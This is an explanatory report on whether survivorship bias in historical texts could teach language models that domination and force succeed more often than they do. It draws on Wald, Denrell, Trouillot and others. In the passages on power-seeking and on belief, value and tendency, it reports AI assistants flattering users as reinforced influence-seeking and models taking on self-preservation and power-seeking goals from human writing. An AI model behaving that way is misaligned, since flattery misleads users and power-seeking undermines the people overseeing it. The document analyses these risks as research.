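# Survivorship bias in training corpora and what AI models learn about power

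## What is the claim about winners' texts and AI models?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mostly from text. People never wrote down most of what happened, and much of what they did write has been lost. If attempts to take power by force leave more writing when they succeed than when they fail, a model trained on that writing could overestimate how often force succeeds. That error might then affect its advice or actions.

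Suppose two men try to seize a throne. One succeeds, reigns for thirty years and pays a chronicler to record his campaign, and monks copy the chronicle for centuries. Guards catch the other man the night before he plans to act, and he is hanged within the week. He leaves no memoir, and his friends burn his letters to avoid being hanged too. Anyone who reads every surviving text about the two men will find one attempt and one success, although the true success rate was one in two.

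Real failures do not always disappear from the record. The plot to blow up the English Parliament in 1605 failed, but it is still one of the best-known conspiracies in the English-speaking world. So the claim is that failures are underrepresented in the texts, and it could be wrong.

Statisticians call the mistake behind it survivorship bias, which means judging a whole group only by the members that passed some selection. The standard example is the work of Abraham Wald, a mathematician in a wartime statistics group at Columbia University, who wanted to know which parts of a bomber were most vulnerable when only the planes that returned could be inspected. In *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (1980), a reprint of memoranda from 1943, Wald works through a hypothetical mission in which 634 planes attack and 32 never return. The returning planes have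 399 hits, only 45 of them on the engines. That low count makes the engines look safer than they are, because planes hit there were more likely to be lost. Based on their exposed area, the engines should have taken nearly 13 percent of all hits, but they account for only about 11 percent of those on the returning planes. Wald estimates that a hit on the engine destroys the plane about 18 percent of the time, the highest rate for any part.

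The popular story, in which Wald persuades the generals not to make a mistake, is partly legend. Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, found very little evidence for its best details, though one of Wald's colleagues recalled that the military had been inclined to protect the parts with the most holes. The memoranda were published by luck. The colleague found a box of old papers when moving house, and the man who sorted through it kept Wald's and judged most of the rest not worth saving.

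Wald knew how many planes had set out, and he could compare the hits he saw with the hits he should have seen. A reader of history lacks this advantage when studying conspiracies, because nobody has a record of how many were attempted.

Leaving failures out of a dataset can distort ideas about causes as well as rates. *The Gold in Bias* (2026), a paper on checking AI designs for bias, gives the example of a hypothetical dataset of software start-ups that are still in business. Technical founders, venture capital and good connections appear to cause success because the dataset omits all the start-ups that had these advantages and failed. A dataset of successful conquerors could make ruthlessness appear to cause success in the same way, by omitting the ruthless people who tried to conquer and failed.

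### How a model learns from text

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training, the developer runs the model over a training corpus, the body of text it learns from. At each position, the model makes its prediction, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the word that actually follows would get a higher probability next time. The program repeats this an enormous number of times.

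The arithmetic ties the model to its corpus. Suppose many passages describe the start of a coup in the same words, and that the next word is "succeeded" in a share *f* of them and "failed" in the rest. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that came. If the model gives "succeeded" a probability *p*, its average penalty is

−*f* log *p* − (1 − *f*) log(1 − *p*),

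which is smallest when *p* equals *f*. So if 70 percent of the coups in the corpus succeed, the best-scoring model gives 70 percent, whatever the share among all the coups that anyone attempted. Nothing in the penalty depends on events that left no text.

Real corpora are messier than this. A model seldom sees the same opening twice, so it has to generalize. The kind of text also matters, because a saga and a political scientist's table of coups contain different success rates. A good model will pick up which of the two it is continuing, but in either case it learns what people write. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes an AI that would estimate truth instead of imitating people. Much of the paper's argument depends on the difference between predicting whether someone would make a statement and working out whether the statement is true.

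On some tasks, models follow the frequencies in text fairly closely. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) tested whether models can judge that one statement follows from another. The models tended to be right when the correct answer agreed with the frequency pattern, and made more mistakes when the pattern was weak or conflicted with the correct answer.

But a model can sometimes infer what its training text leaves out. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) examines models trained on captioned images. People expect bananas to be yellow, so they rarely write "yellow banana", and "green banana" is the more common phrase. The models can still handle yellow bananas by combining "yellow" and "banana", which each appear often in captions. They do much worse when captions omit things that are harder to piece together this way, such as the order of events,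 because "before a game" looks nothing like "before an exam". A model might be able to infer the failure rate of coups from what it has learned about armies and governments, or it might fail to do so and rely on the stories instead.

A base model, which has only been pretrained, mostly just continues text. Post-training turns it into an assistant. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) takes as standard a recipe of pretraining by prediction followed by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns reward, with the reward based on human feedback. Developers also train on examples of good answers. Much of this training targets conduct, such as refusing to plan a coup, and may not change what the model expects, such as how often coups succeed.

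### Domination and power-seeking

Domination means getting one's way by force, threat or coercive control. Power-seeking is broader and means trying to gain or keep control over people, resources or decisions by any means, including cooperation. Someone who runs for mayor is seeking power without dominating anyone, and so is a small party that joins a coalition in return for the finance ministry. An officer who arrests the president is both seeking power and dominating.

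Tests of AI models often fail to separate seeking influence from favoring force. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), a paper about adjusting a model's behavior by changing its internal computations, includes a set of questions on "power-seeking inclination". One role it assigns wants ever more authority and control, while the opposite role values humility, collaboration and shared control. A politician who builds a broad alliance to win high office would have trouble choosing between them. A model that leans toward the first role on such questions has shown a preference for gaining influence, but not for using force.

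Thorstad (2026) points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that most people pursue some money and influence, but far fewer would do so at great cost to others, and hardly anyone wants control over all of humanity.

The claim about winners' texts depends on a comparison between force and elections. Losing candidates may leave less writing than winning ones, just as failed plotters leave less than successful ones. If the gap is equally wide for both, the corpus makes ambition in general look more successful than it is, without favoring force over elections.

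### From events to conduct

The claim has five stages: events, the records of them, the training corpus, the model's expectations and the model's conduct. For the claim to hold, a skew has to carry over from each stage to the next.

The claim starts with attempts to take or hold power by force. The base rate is the share of all such attempts, recorded or not, that succeed. If it were very high, a model that expected force to win would be right.

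Survivorship bias arises only if successful attempts to gain power leave text more often than failed ones, or leave more of it. This is plausible for a conqueror with a court chronicler, but less so for a failed plotter whose trial produced extensive records.

Archivists, publishers, the people who scan old books and the developers who filter web pages then decide which records reach the corpus, and their choices can widen the skew or narrow it. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), on the use of AI in public deliberation, argues that the language of elite groups is likely to be better represented in training data, but acknowledges that text gathered from the web covers a broader sample of society than many hand-labeled datasets.

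The model forms expectations from the corpus. It may reproduce the proportions in the text, correct them with other knowledge, or exaggerate them. For example, *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes models that pick the more common of two wordings at a higher rate than its share of the text.

Finally, for the claim to hold, a model that expects force to work must behave differently because of that expectation, when it gives advice or when it acts on its own as an agent. That difference must also remain after post-training.

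Evidence for one step in the argument does not establish the others. Chronicles could strongly favor conquerors and still make up too little of a modern corpus to affect what a model learns. A model that tries to gain control in an experiment may have learned to do so from science fiction, or from rewards for finishing tasks by any means, rather than from gaps in the historical record.

### Belief, value and tendency

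"Learning that power pays" could describe any of three changes in a model. It might acquire a *belief* that domination works, meaning that it assigns a high probability to the success of coups, threats and similar tactics. It might come to *value* power, preferring outcomes in which it has control regardless of what the control is useful for. Or it might acquire a behavioral *tendency* to seek power.

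A person can easily have the belief that force succeeds, the desire for power, or the tendency to act in ways that gain it without having the other two. A historian may be convinced that most coups succeed, yet detest all of them and never plot to take power. A courtier may long for the crown but think that usurpers nearly always end badly, and never try to seize it. A clerk who has learned that agreeing with the boss goes down well may gain a lot of influence in the office without ever having wanted power or formed a view on whether force succeeds.

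Many AI assistants closely resemble the clerk. They flatter their users because human raters tend to reward answers that match their own views. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, counts this flattery as influence-seeking that training has reinforced. It also distinguishes faulty training inputs, such as bad data or rewards, from flawed beliefs and goals inside the model, but acknowledges that the line between them may not be clear.

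Philosophers have debated in a different setting whether beliefs about power lead to a tendency to seek it. *The Selfish Machine* recounts the view that AI systems will have no drive for dominance because natural selection did not produce them. The usual reply is that power helps with almost any goal, so a capable system may seek it without caring about it for its own sake. Thorstad objects that money would help with many of his goals, yet it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, since he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. His objection applies equally here, because a model could badly overrate domination and still not dominate if it cares enough about other things.

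Missing failures distort a model's estimate of how often something works, which could affect its behavior if it chooses actions by their estimated chance of success. Text can also affect behavior without creating a false estimate. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that human writing is the work of people with goals, and that a model trained to continue it will take on those goals, including self-preservation and the pursuit of power. Restoring accounts of every failed plot to the corpus would not prevent this, because it would add more plotters to imitate.

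### Has anyone tested the whole chain?

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have traced survivorship bias all the way from events to a model's behavior. The closest statement of the idea comes from finance. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (Kong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that if pretraining text focuses on large, famous companies that survived, a model will learn associations that fit those companies better than companies in general. It cites findings that models favor the shares of large companies when the evidence conflicts, and that a model's confidence rises with the size of the firm. Both findings fit the argument, but they would also fit a model that had simply read more about large firms, whether or not failed firms were missing from the text. Even in finance, where survivorship bias is a well-known concern, research on language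 models rarely mentions it. Of the 164 such papers that Kong and colleagues reviewed, only two (1.2 percent) did.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) includes a survivorship bias test of how models reason about figures in a prompt. The model sees either nearly identical scores on a characteristic for good and bad items, or the scores of the good items only. It then rates how much that characteristic matters for telling good from bad, and a higher rating in the second case counts as bias. A model could do well on this test and still have learned a badly skewed picture of history from pretraining.

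To test the claim properly, researchers would need to count attempts at power, including failures, from a source other than the corpus, and measure how much text each attempt left. They would then train two models that differed only in whether the missing failures had been added to the training data, and compare the models' estimates, then their behavior. This is at least feasible in finance, since stock exchanges have records of the companies they delisted. Conspiracies that collapsed before anyone acted often left no record to add.

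## How can missing failures make domination look successful?

Simple arithmetic gives the size of the distortion that missing failures cause. Call the share of events of one kind that leave a text in the corpus the *recording rate* of those events. Suppose people make *N* attempts at something, and a share *t* of the attempts succeed. If successes have a recording rate of *s* and failures a recording rate of *u*, the corpus contains *N* × *t* × *s* successes and *N* × (1 − *t*) × *u* failures. Dividing the successes by the failures gives the odds of success that a reader sees:

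recorded odds = *t* / (1 − *t*) × *s* / *u*

If *t* is the true success rate, the true odds of success are *t* / (1 − *t*). The recorded odds are the true odds times the recording rate of successes divided by the recording rate of failures. A method that works 20 times in 100 has true odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. If successes are nine times as likely as failures to be recorded, the recorded odds are 2.25, so the method succeeds in 69 percent of recorded cases.

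The same formula works when events leave several texts each, if the average number of texts per event replaces the recording rate. Suppose one in five attempts to seize a throne succeeds, and each success leaves fifty texts while each failure leaves five. Then 71 percent of the texts are about successes, even though every failure is recorded.

### Comparing domination with cooperation

The claim about winners' texts depends on how force compares with other routes to power. Suppose that 20 of 100 attempts at domination succeed, and 40 of 100 attempts at cooperation. (These numbers are invented, not measured success rates.) Suppose also that chroniclers record 90 percent of the dominators' successes but only 30 percent of the cooperators', perhaps because a conquest makes a better story than a coalition agreement, and 10 percent of failures of either kind. The table also includes a variant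 in which they record cooperators' successes at the same rate as dominators'.

| Strategy | True success rate | Successes recorded | Failures recorded | Success rate in the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domination | 20% | 18 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 69% |
| Cooperation, with 30% of successes recorded | 40% | 12 of 40 | 6 of 60 | 67% |
| Cooperation, with 90% of successes recorded | 40% | 36 of 40 | 6 of 60 | 86% |

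With the unequal recording rates, domination comes out slightly ahead, although cooperation works twice as often. When the rates are the same for both strategies, both look much more successful than they are, but cooperation keeps its lead. The order reverses only if the record loses failures, relative to successes, more heavily for domination than for cooperation.

The imbalance in recording also has to be large enough. Cooperation's true odds of success are about 2.7 times domination's, so domination looks more successful only if its ratio of recording rates, successes to failures, is more than 2.7 times cooperation's. In the example, the ratios are 9 for domination and 3 for cooperation, which is just enough. If the chroniclers had recorded 80 percent of the dominators' successes instead of 90, the two strategies would have tied at 67 percent.

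Epidemiologists face the same problem when illness affects who ends up in a study. They often compare groups by the odds ratio, which is the odds in one group divided by the odds in the other. *The Directions of Selection Bias* (2016) shows that the odds ratio in a selected sample stays correct if selection depends only on the outcome, as it does when both strategies have the same pair of recording rates. It also stays correct if selection depends only on the group. Suppose chroniclers record 90 percent of attempts at domination and 10 percent of attempts at cooperation, whether they succeed or fail. Nine tenths of the recorded attempts are then about domination, but the record still shows the correct success rates of 20 and 40 percent.

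Equal recording rates can still lead people to the wrong choice, because people weigh the chance of success against the size of the prize. Suppose that winning by force brings 1.5 times as much as winning by cooperation, and that failure costs nothing. At the true rates, force is worth 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.30 per attempt and cooperation 0.40. At the recorded rates of 69 and 86 percent, force is worth 1.04 and cooperation 0.86. Cooperation still succeeds more often in the record, but force now looks like the better choice because its success rate started lower and had more room to rise. The difference between 20 and 69 percent also matters to anyone deciding whether to attempt a coup at all.

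### Why risky strategies look good among survivors

So far, this report has treated every attempt as either a success or a failure. When results vary by degree, missing failures can make one strategy look better than the other, even if everyone applies the same rule to both.

Managers learn by watching other firms, but they can watch only the ones that have survived, and business books concentrate on the most successful of those. In *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003), Jerker Denrell, who studies how organizations learn, shows that a risky practice can seem to improve performance among the survivors even if it makes no difference across all the firms that tried it. For example, betting everything on one project can look better than spreading the money across several.

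Suppose that two practices both have an average result of 0, and that their results follow the familiar bell curve. The cautious practice has a standard deviation of 1 and the risky one a standard deviation of 2, so its results are twice as spread out. Any firm with a result below −1 goes bankrupt and disappears from view. For a practice with standard deviation *σ*, the average among the survivors is

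*σ* × *φ*(−1/*σ*) / (1 − *Φ*(−1/*σ*)),

where *φ* is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and *Φ* is the share of the curve below that point. This comes to about 0.29 for the cautious practice and 1.02 for the risky one. Neither practice helps on average, but someone who studies the survivors will conclude that taking risks pays.

The same cutoff removes 31 percent of the risky results but only 16 percent of the cautious ones, so the risky practice loses more of its disasters while keeping all its triumphs. In *Chance Explanations in the Management Sciences*, Denrell, Fang and Liu (2015) show more generally that when performance follows a bell curve, the expected performance of survivors rises with the variance, because only the upper tail matters for them. Kong and colleagues describe how financial datasets that leave out delisted companies similarly contain fewer of the worst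 outcomes.

Looking only at the most spectacular results has an even stronger effect. If equal numbers of firms adopt the two practices, about 98 percent of the results above 3 come from the risky one. Denrell, Fang and Liu point out that a practice is also more likely to produce the single best result if it has many adopters, because a large sample contains more extreme values. If far more people have tried to gain a throne by force than by negotiation, the most spectacular rise to power on record will probably be violent, even if both methods work equally well.

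Whether missing failures make domination look successful depends on how risky domination is and whether its worst failures go unrecorded. A man who tries to seize the throne may become king or be executed, while a man who bargains for a post at court will usually end up somewhere in between. If that is typical, force is the riskier strategy, and it looks better when the worst results are missing from the record. But some of the worst results are well recorded, including Napoleon's invasion of Russia.

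Writers can also distort the failures they do record. Krakovsky (2004), in an article on Denrell's research, reports his view that people call the same behavior visionary when it turns out well and reckless when it turns out badly. Denrell recalled a seminar speaker who praised serial entrepreneurs for persisting after early failures and winning support from skeptics. Denrell thought someone would also need these traits "in order to fail spectacularly". If historians write about usurpers this way, a reader may find plenty of failed usurpers in the record without noticing that they did the same things as the successful ones.

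Denrell and Kovács (2015) showed in *The Effect of Selection Bias in Studies of Fads and Fashions* how selection can distort conclusions drawn from real text. They followed 662,868 words that first appeared in the *New York Times* between 1990 and 2006. About 63 percent appeared only once, and only about 3 percent reached ten mentions in a year. They compared estimates from all the words with estimates from only those that had become popular and later declined. In the selected group, a recent rise in a word's use seemed to increase its later use more, and competition seemed to hold it back less. Their simulations produced this apparent momentum even when past increases had no effect. A historian who studied only empires that had once been large could make the same mistake and conclude that each conquest makes the next one easier and that rivals hardly matter.

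### Why the greatest winners may not be the most able

In *Top Performers Are Not the Most Impressive When Extreme Performance Indicates Unreliability* (2012), Denrell and his colleague Chengwei Liu showed that when luck can strongly affect results, the people with the very best results may be less able, on average, than people who did somewhat less well. Even a reader who knows how often force fails therefore has reason to doubt that the greatest conquerors are worth learning from just because they won so much.

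One of their models gives each simulated person a level of skill and a series of tasks. Each success raises the chance of succeeding at the next task, and each failure lowers it. Without this feedback, the number of successes rises steadily with skill. With strong feedback, the people with the most successes have less skill on average than those a little below them. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* explains this model for general readers. A second model replaces the feedback with large random variation and gets a similar result.

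Denrell explains on his website that extreme performance indicates strong rich-get-richer dynamics more than exceptional skill. In some wars, for example, every battle might be a fresh contest, and even an excellent general would win only about eight in ten. In others, whoever wins the first battle might take over the loser's army and then win nearly every battle after it. A general who won ten out of ten probably fought in the second kind of war, where luck in the first battle may have decided the rest. Eight wins out of ten would be better evidence of skill, because that general probably had to win each battle separately.

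This example includes every general, including those who failed, yet it would still mislead anyone who copied the most successful one. Adding the missing failures to a corpus would therefore not remove the problem.

Experiments and income data give the idea some support. Denrell and Liu's *When Reinforcing Processes Generate an Outcome-Quality Dip* (2021) describes an online music experiment in which separate groups of listeners chose among the same 48 songs. A song of medium quality became the most popular in one of eight groups after an early lead. Oikofuge reports a 2023 study by Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol that compared the earnings of about 49,000 Swedish men with their cognitive test scores from military service. Scores rose with earnings through the middle of the range, then leveled off above about 600,000 kronor a year (roughly €60,000) and dipped slightly at the very top. This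 fits the model, but the test did not measure motivation or social skills, which may matter more at that level.

In the 2012 model, the evaluator does not know how strong the feedback is and infers from an extreme result that it must be strong. Denrell and Liu note in the later paper that this reasoning fails if everyone already knows the feedback is strong. In their newer model, quality first rises with success, then falls in the middle and rises again at the top. They found this pattern in the ratings of action and adventure films, but not in those of dramas, where feedback is weaker.

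Whether survivors tend to be skilled also depends on how extreme luck can be and how long it lasts. *When More Selection is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) simulated an industry of 50 firms, half of them highly skilled at the start. Each period, the worst tenth went out of business and new firms replaced them. When each firm's luck was fixed for life and followed a bell curve, the share of skilled firms kept rising. When fixed luck came from a distribution with much more extreme values, the share rose at first and then fell back toward one half, because the firms that lasted longest were mostly the extremely lucky ones. When firms drew new luck every period, selection favored skill under both distributions. By the same reasoning, a king's thirty-year reign is better evidence of ability if he survived a series of unrelated crises than if he benefited throughout from one piece of luck.

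A long run of victories can be weak evidence for the same reason. In an example from Denrell, Liu and Maslach's *Underdogs and One-hit Wonders* (2022), half of the people are highly able, and a first success raises the probability that someone is highly able from 50 to 60 percent. That success also brings resources that make further success easier at any level of ability, so a second success raises the probability only to about 64 percent. Someone who fails at first has a 40 percent chance of being highly able, but a success after that failure raises it to about 63 percent, because few less able people recover from a bad start. By this logic, a conqueror's tenth victory adds little evidence that his methods work, because he won it with armies and taxes from the nine provinces he had already conquered.

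### When failures leave more text than successes

The selection formula also allows failures to be recorded more often than successes. A blackmailer whose victim pays and keeps quiet may leave no record, while one whose victim goes to the police leaves a case file and perhaps a newspaper story. Suppose that 60 of 100 blackmail attempts succeed, and that 5 percent of the successes and 50 percent of the failures leave a text. The record then contains 3 successes and 20 failures, a success rate of 13 percent. Anyone who learned about blackmail from these texts would think it rarely works, even though most attempts in this example succeed.

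Other forms of domination could follow the same pattern. A threat that frightens everyone into obedience may never lead to an event worth reporting, and a rigged election that nobody detects is recorded as an ordinary election. Conquerors, however, usually want people to know about their conquests. A corpus could therefore make open conquest look more successful than it is and quiet coercion look less successful, and a single correction for "domination" would make one of these errors worse.

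### What a reader can infer from the record alone

A reader who knew the recording rates for successes and failures could recover the true odds of success by dividing the recorded odds by the ratio of the first rate to the second. Without those rates, the record is compatible with almost any success rate. For example, the chroniclers recorded 18 successes and 8 failures for domination. If they recorded 90 percent of successes and 10 percent of failures, there were 20 successes and 80 failures, and the true success rate is 20 percent. If they recorded half of each, there were 36 successes and 16 failures, and the rate is 69 percent. If they recorded 10 percent of successes and 80 percent of failures, there were 180 successes and 10 failures, and the rate is 95 percent.

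More text of the same kind does not help the reader choose among the three explanations. With ten times as much, the reader would have 180 successes and 80 failures, and each explanation would fit as well as before. A larger sample reduces random error, but the error here comes from how events get into the sample.

According to *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019), the probability of an outcome given a strategy can be recovered from a selected sample only if, among people who used the same strategy, the outcome doesn't affect who gets into the sample. Survivorship bias violates this condition. If selection depends only on the outcome, a reader can still recover the odds ratio between two strategies. *Causal inference to detect selection bias in road safety epidemiology* (2016) shows that this is no longer possible when selection depends on both the outcome and the exposure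 being compared (here, the strategy). This applies to the first example above, because chroniclers cared about both who had won and how.

Assumptions can narrow the range of possible success rates. If successes are at least as likely as failures to leave a text, domination's true success rate is no higher than the recorded 69 percent. If successes are also at most ten times as likely to leave one, the true rate is at least 18 percent. This range is wide, but it rules out the idea that domination nearly always works.

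Researchers used this approach early in the COVID-19 pandemic to estimate how many people were infected, because the people tested were not a random sample. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) found that assuming only the direction of the selection was enough to rule out a death rate like that of flu. Assumptions about its strength gave much tighter limits but were harder to defend. Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, concluded that better data, above all from random testing, would be more satisfactory than stronger assumptions.

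Researchers have measured the distortion in finance, where records of the failures survive. *Survivorship Bias in Emerging Market Small-Cap Indices* (2026) cites estimates that leaving out defunct investment funds overstates average returns by 1 to 2 percent a year. For past conspiracies, the best substitutes are sources that listed attempts before anyone knew the outcome, or whose authors had their own reasons to record failures.

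## Which parts of the past survive in writing?

For most periods of history, nobody has measured how often successes and failures were recorded. Historians have instead studied how records are created and lost. They use the term "archival silence" for something missing from the record because of how people made, kept or used records. Some silences hide failures, as the claim about winners' texts requires, but others hide successes, or the poor whether or not they succeeded.

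In *Silencing the Past* (1995), the Haitian historian Michel-Rolph Trouillot distinguishes four moments at which silences enter history: when people create sources, when they assemble archives, when writers draw on the archives to tell a story, and when later generations decide what the story means. The moments overlap in practice, and each kind of silence needs its own remedy. His main example is the Haitian Revolution of 1791 to 1804, in which enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue ended slavery, defeated Napoleon's army and founded a state.

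### The colonel and the palace

Jean-Baptiste Sans Souci was an enslaved African, probably from the Congo, who commanded a rebel camp from the first months of the uprising and became a colonel under its leader, Toussaint Louverture. In 1802 Napoleon sent General Leclerc to retake the colony and restore slavery. Louverture's generals, including Henry Christophe, surrendered and fought for some months on the French side. Sans Souci broke away in July and fought both the French and the generals from the mountains. Trouillot recounts that Leclerc lost 400 men in one day's offensive against him. When the generals turned against France again in the autumn, Sans Souci refused to serve under men he considered traitors. Christophe invited him to a meeting, where Christophe's soldiers bayoneted him to death. Christophe later became king of northern Haiti and built a palace named Sans Souci very near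 the spot.

The silences began with the sources. Christophe had his portrait painted, but there is no known image of Colonel Sans Souci. He first appears in writing in the account of a minor French official whom the rebels captured in 1791. The official spent one night in his camp and described him as "a very bad lot".

We can't tell from the colonel's case whether he left few traces because he lost or because he was a former slave. In another of Trouillot's examples, the outcome clearly matters. On Caribbean plantations, owners and overseers often did not register a newborn slave who seemed unlikely to live, since they could add the child later. They did this to keep accounts practically, not to conceal births. In an invented example, 100 babies are born, 30 die before anyone registers them, and 10 of the remaining 70 die later in childhood. The death rate calculated from the register would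 be 14 percent, when the true rate is 40 percent. This is survivorship bias, and it can arise without any wish to flatter anyone. Conspiracies would go missing in the same way if people wrote about them only once they seemed to be making progress.

At the second moment, somebody collects the sources. General Rochambeau, who succeeded Leclerc, kept papers that are now in Florida. They contain more than fifty entries on Fressinet, a fairly minor French general, eleven on Christophe and one on Sans Souci, although Sans Souci had forced both armies to change their tactics. Trouillot concludes that the outcome of an event does not determine in any simple way how it enters history. Christophe defeated Sans Souci and has more entries than he does, but Fressinet has more than either, even though the French lost the war. Belonging to the army that kept the files counted for more here than winning,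 because a French commander had more reason to keep letters about his own officers.

The third moment is the writing of narratives. Sans Souci's rank of colonel and his early role in the uprising had been in print since the late eighteenth century, but most writers mentioned him without his rank or even his first name and treated his campaign as a detail of the war against France. Trouillot added no new facts. He used published material to give Sans Souci a story of his own. For a training corpus, this kind of silence matters as much as a lost document, because a failure that appears in one memoir has little weight when a thousand books retell a success.

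In these narratives, losing did count against Sans Souci. The nineteenth-century Haitian historian Beaubrun Ardouin hated Christophe, yet he took Christophe's side when describing a confrontation with Sans Souci, and ended the scene with the words "The Barbarian was defeated." Trouillot explains that Christophe had beaten the French and Sans Souci had not, and that a war among the revolutionaries spoiled the national epic. Ardouin also belonged to a French-speaking elite that looked down on African-born rebels. Sans Souci's defeat and his origins both counted against him, and one case is not enough to separate their effects.

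By the fourth moment, even people who knew the facts missed their meaning. The French general Pamphile de Lacroix had known both men. In his memoirs, he recounts a conversation with Christophe about the colonel, and sixty pages later he mentions the palace by name without noting the connection. Later writers traced the name to Frederick the Great's palace at Potsdam, also called Sans Souci. But a German geographer who visited Christophe's palace eight days after his death described its European style at length without mentioning Potsdam.

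Trouillot thinks Christophe named the palace after his victim to absorb the man's power. He compares it with a tradition from Dahomey, in West Africa, about a conqueror who built a palace over the body of the ruler he had killed. This is a guess, though Christophe did have soldiers from Dahomey. If it is right, Christophe hid his rival by making the name so prominent that people stopped thinking of the man.

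### A victory that historians left out

Winning is not enough to get an event into the history books. The Haitian Revolution succeeded, but Trouillot argues in the chapter *An Unthinkable History* that most Western writers ignored it or played it down because they could not imagine that slaves were capable of revolution.

In 1790 a French colonist assured his wife that a slave revolt was impossible and that he slept with his doors and windows open. The uprising began the next year, and when the news reached Paris, Jean-Pierre Brissot, a founder of the antislavery Society of the Friends of the Blacks, argued that it had to be false. He said fifty thousand slaves could not have organized so quickly, and French troops would have beaten them if they had. In February 1802 Leclerc predicted that his war would be over in two weeks. It lasted almost two years, and he died before it ended in a French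 defeat.

The planters saw resistance, but they explained each case separately. They said one slave had run away because his master was unusually cruel, and another because he was hungry. They could therefore record every failure of control in their letters without taking any of them as evidence that slavery itself might fail.

Trouillot finds the same two habits, denial and explaining away, among later historians. Popular works and textbooks tended to leave the revolution out. A Penguin dictionary of modern history covering 1789 to 1945 had no entry for Haiti or Saint-Domingue, although France lost more men there than at Waterloo. Specialists could not leave the revolution out, but many credited it to royalist plotters or other outsiders, and some attributed the French defeat to yellow fever. Trouillot grants that the specialist research has been fairly sound since the 1940s, and historians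 have written much more about Haiti since his book came out.

Leaving out this one war removes a success from the list of slave revolts and a failure from the list of imperial reconquests. A reader of such histories would underestimate how often rebels win and overestimate how often empires do. This bias favors whoever already holds power, which is different from a belief that force usually works. It could even make a reader more pessimistic about coups and uprisings.

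### Reading the files of the people in charge

People who could not write sometimes appear in the papers of those who ruled them. The Indian historian Ranajit Guha studied peasant revolts under British rule, largely through the reports of officials who had put them down. In *The Prose of Counter-Insurgency* (1983), he searches these reports for evidence the officials had not meant to give. He read their complaints about fanatics disturbing the peace as signs that peasants were fighting for a different order. Details that the officials noted for their own reasons, such as which buildings the rebels burned, can reveal what the rebels wanted. Guha also found that later historians, including some who sympathized with the peasants, followed the officials in treating a revolt as a reaction to hunger or agitators, and seldom as something the peasants had thought about and decided to do.

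Guha's evidence on outcomes runs against the simple version of the claim. In another book from 1983, *Elementary Aspects of Peasant Insurgency in Colonial India*, he counted at least 110 known revolts in 117 years. None ended British rule, but they left many records, because a government facing a revolt writes reports, issues troop orders and holds trials. The rebels' own accounts of their reasons are mostly missing. The files also record many successful uses of force, since each defeated revolt was a victory for the government.

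Records of slavery can be very thin. Saidiya Hartman's essay *Venus in Two Acts* (2008) is about two girls who died on the slave ship *Recovery*. Its captain was tried for their murder in London in 1792 and acquitted. The legal record has a fair amount about the death of one girl but hardly anything about the other, who appears under the name Venus. Hartman wanted to write a story in which the two girls had been friends, but decided against it because she had no evidence for it. She uses the term "critical fabulation" for writing that imagines what might have happened while making clear where the evidence stops. Her essay is about who could leave testimony, not how often any course of action succeeded.

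Marisa Fuentes's *Dispossessed Lives* (2016) draws on records from eighteenth-century Barbados, including newspaper notices that owners placed when enslaved people escaped. A notice might describe a woman's scars so that strangers could recognize her. Fuentes treats the description as evidence of what the woman had been through, and traces the streets she would have had to use to escape.

Runaway notices could help correct for survivorship bias, because owners paid for them before knowing whether the escape would succeed. They are still incomplete, since few owners would have advertised for someone they caught the same afternoon. They also record only the moments when an owner's control failed, because he had nothing to advertise while it held.

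### How much writing has disappeared?

None of these historians could say what share of all the writing from their period had survived. For medieval literature, researchers have estimated it.

Kestemont, Karsdorp and colleagues (2022), in *Forgotten Books*, borrowed a method from ecology. A biologist who surveys a forest will miss some of its rare species. If many species turned up only once and few turned up twice, there are probably many more that the survey missed. Kestemont's team treated each literary work as a species and each surviving manuscript of it as a sighting. If *f*₁ works survive in one copy and *f*₂ in exactly two, the number of lost works is at least about

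*f*₁² / (2*f*₂).

The formula is easiest to understand if every work has the same prospects of survival. Suppose the number of surviving copies per work follows the Poisson distribution, the standard one for counts of rare, independent events, with an average of *m*. The shares of works with no copies, one copy and two copies are then *e*^(−*m*), *m* *e*^(−*m*) and *m*² *e*^(−*m*) / 2. Squaring the second share and dividing by twice the third gives exactly the first, the share of works that have been lost. If some works had better prospects than others, the formula underestimates the losses, so it sets only a minimum.

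The team counted 799 surviving works of chivalric and heroic fiction in six languages, such as the stories of King Arthur. Of these, 326 survive in one copy and 143 in two. From these counts, the team estimated that at least about 372 other works have been lost, so at most about 68 percent of the original works survive. Using a related method, they estimated that there were once at least about 40,600 manuscripts of these works, so the 3,648 that survive are at most about 9 percent of the total.

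| Language | Surviving works | In one copy | In two copies | Share of works surviving | Share of manuscripts surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 69 | 42 | 8 | 39% | 5% |
| Dutch | 75 | 45 | 13 | 49% | 8% |
| French | 222 | 90 | 21 | 54% | 5% |
| Icelandic | 117 | 44 | 28 | 77% | 17% |
| German | 128 | 36 | 19 | 79% | 15% |
| Irish | 188 | 69 | 54 | 81% | 19% |

French was the most prestigious of these literatures, yet it lost nearly half its works, while Irish lost about a fifth. Kestemont and colleagues point to how evenly scribes spread their copies across works. A few French works had very many copies and many others had very few, so random losses wiped out a lot of the rarer ones. Irish and Icelandic copies were spread more evenly.

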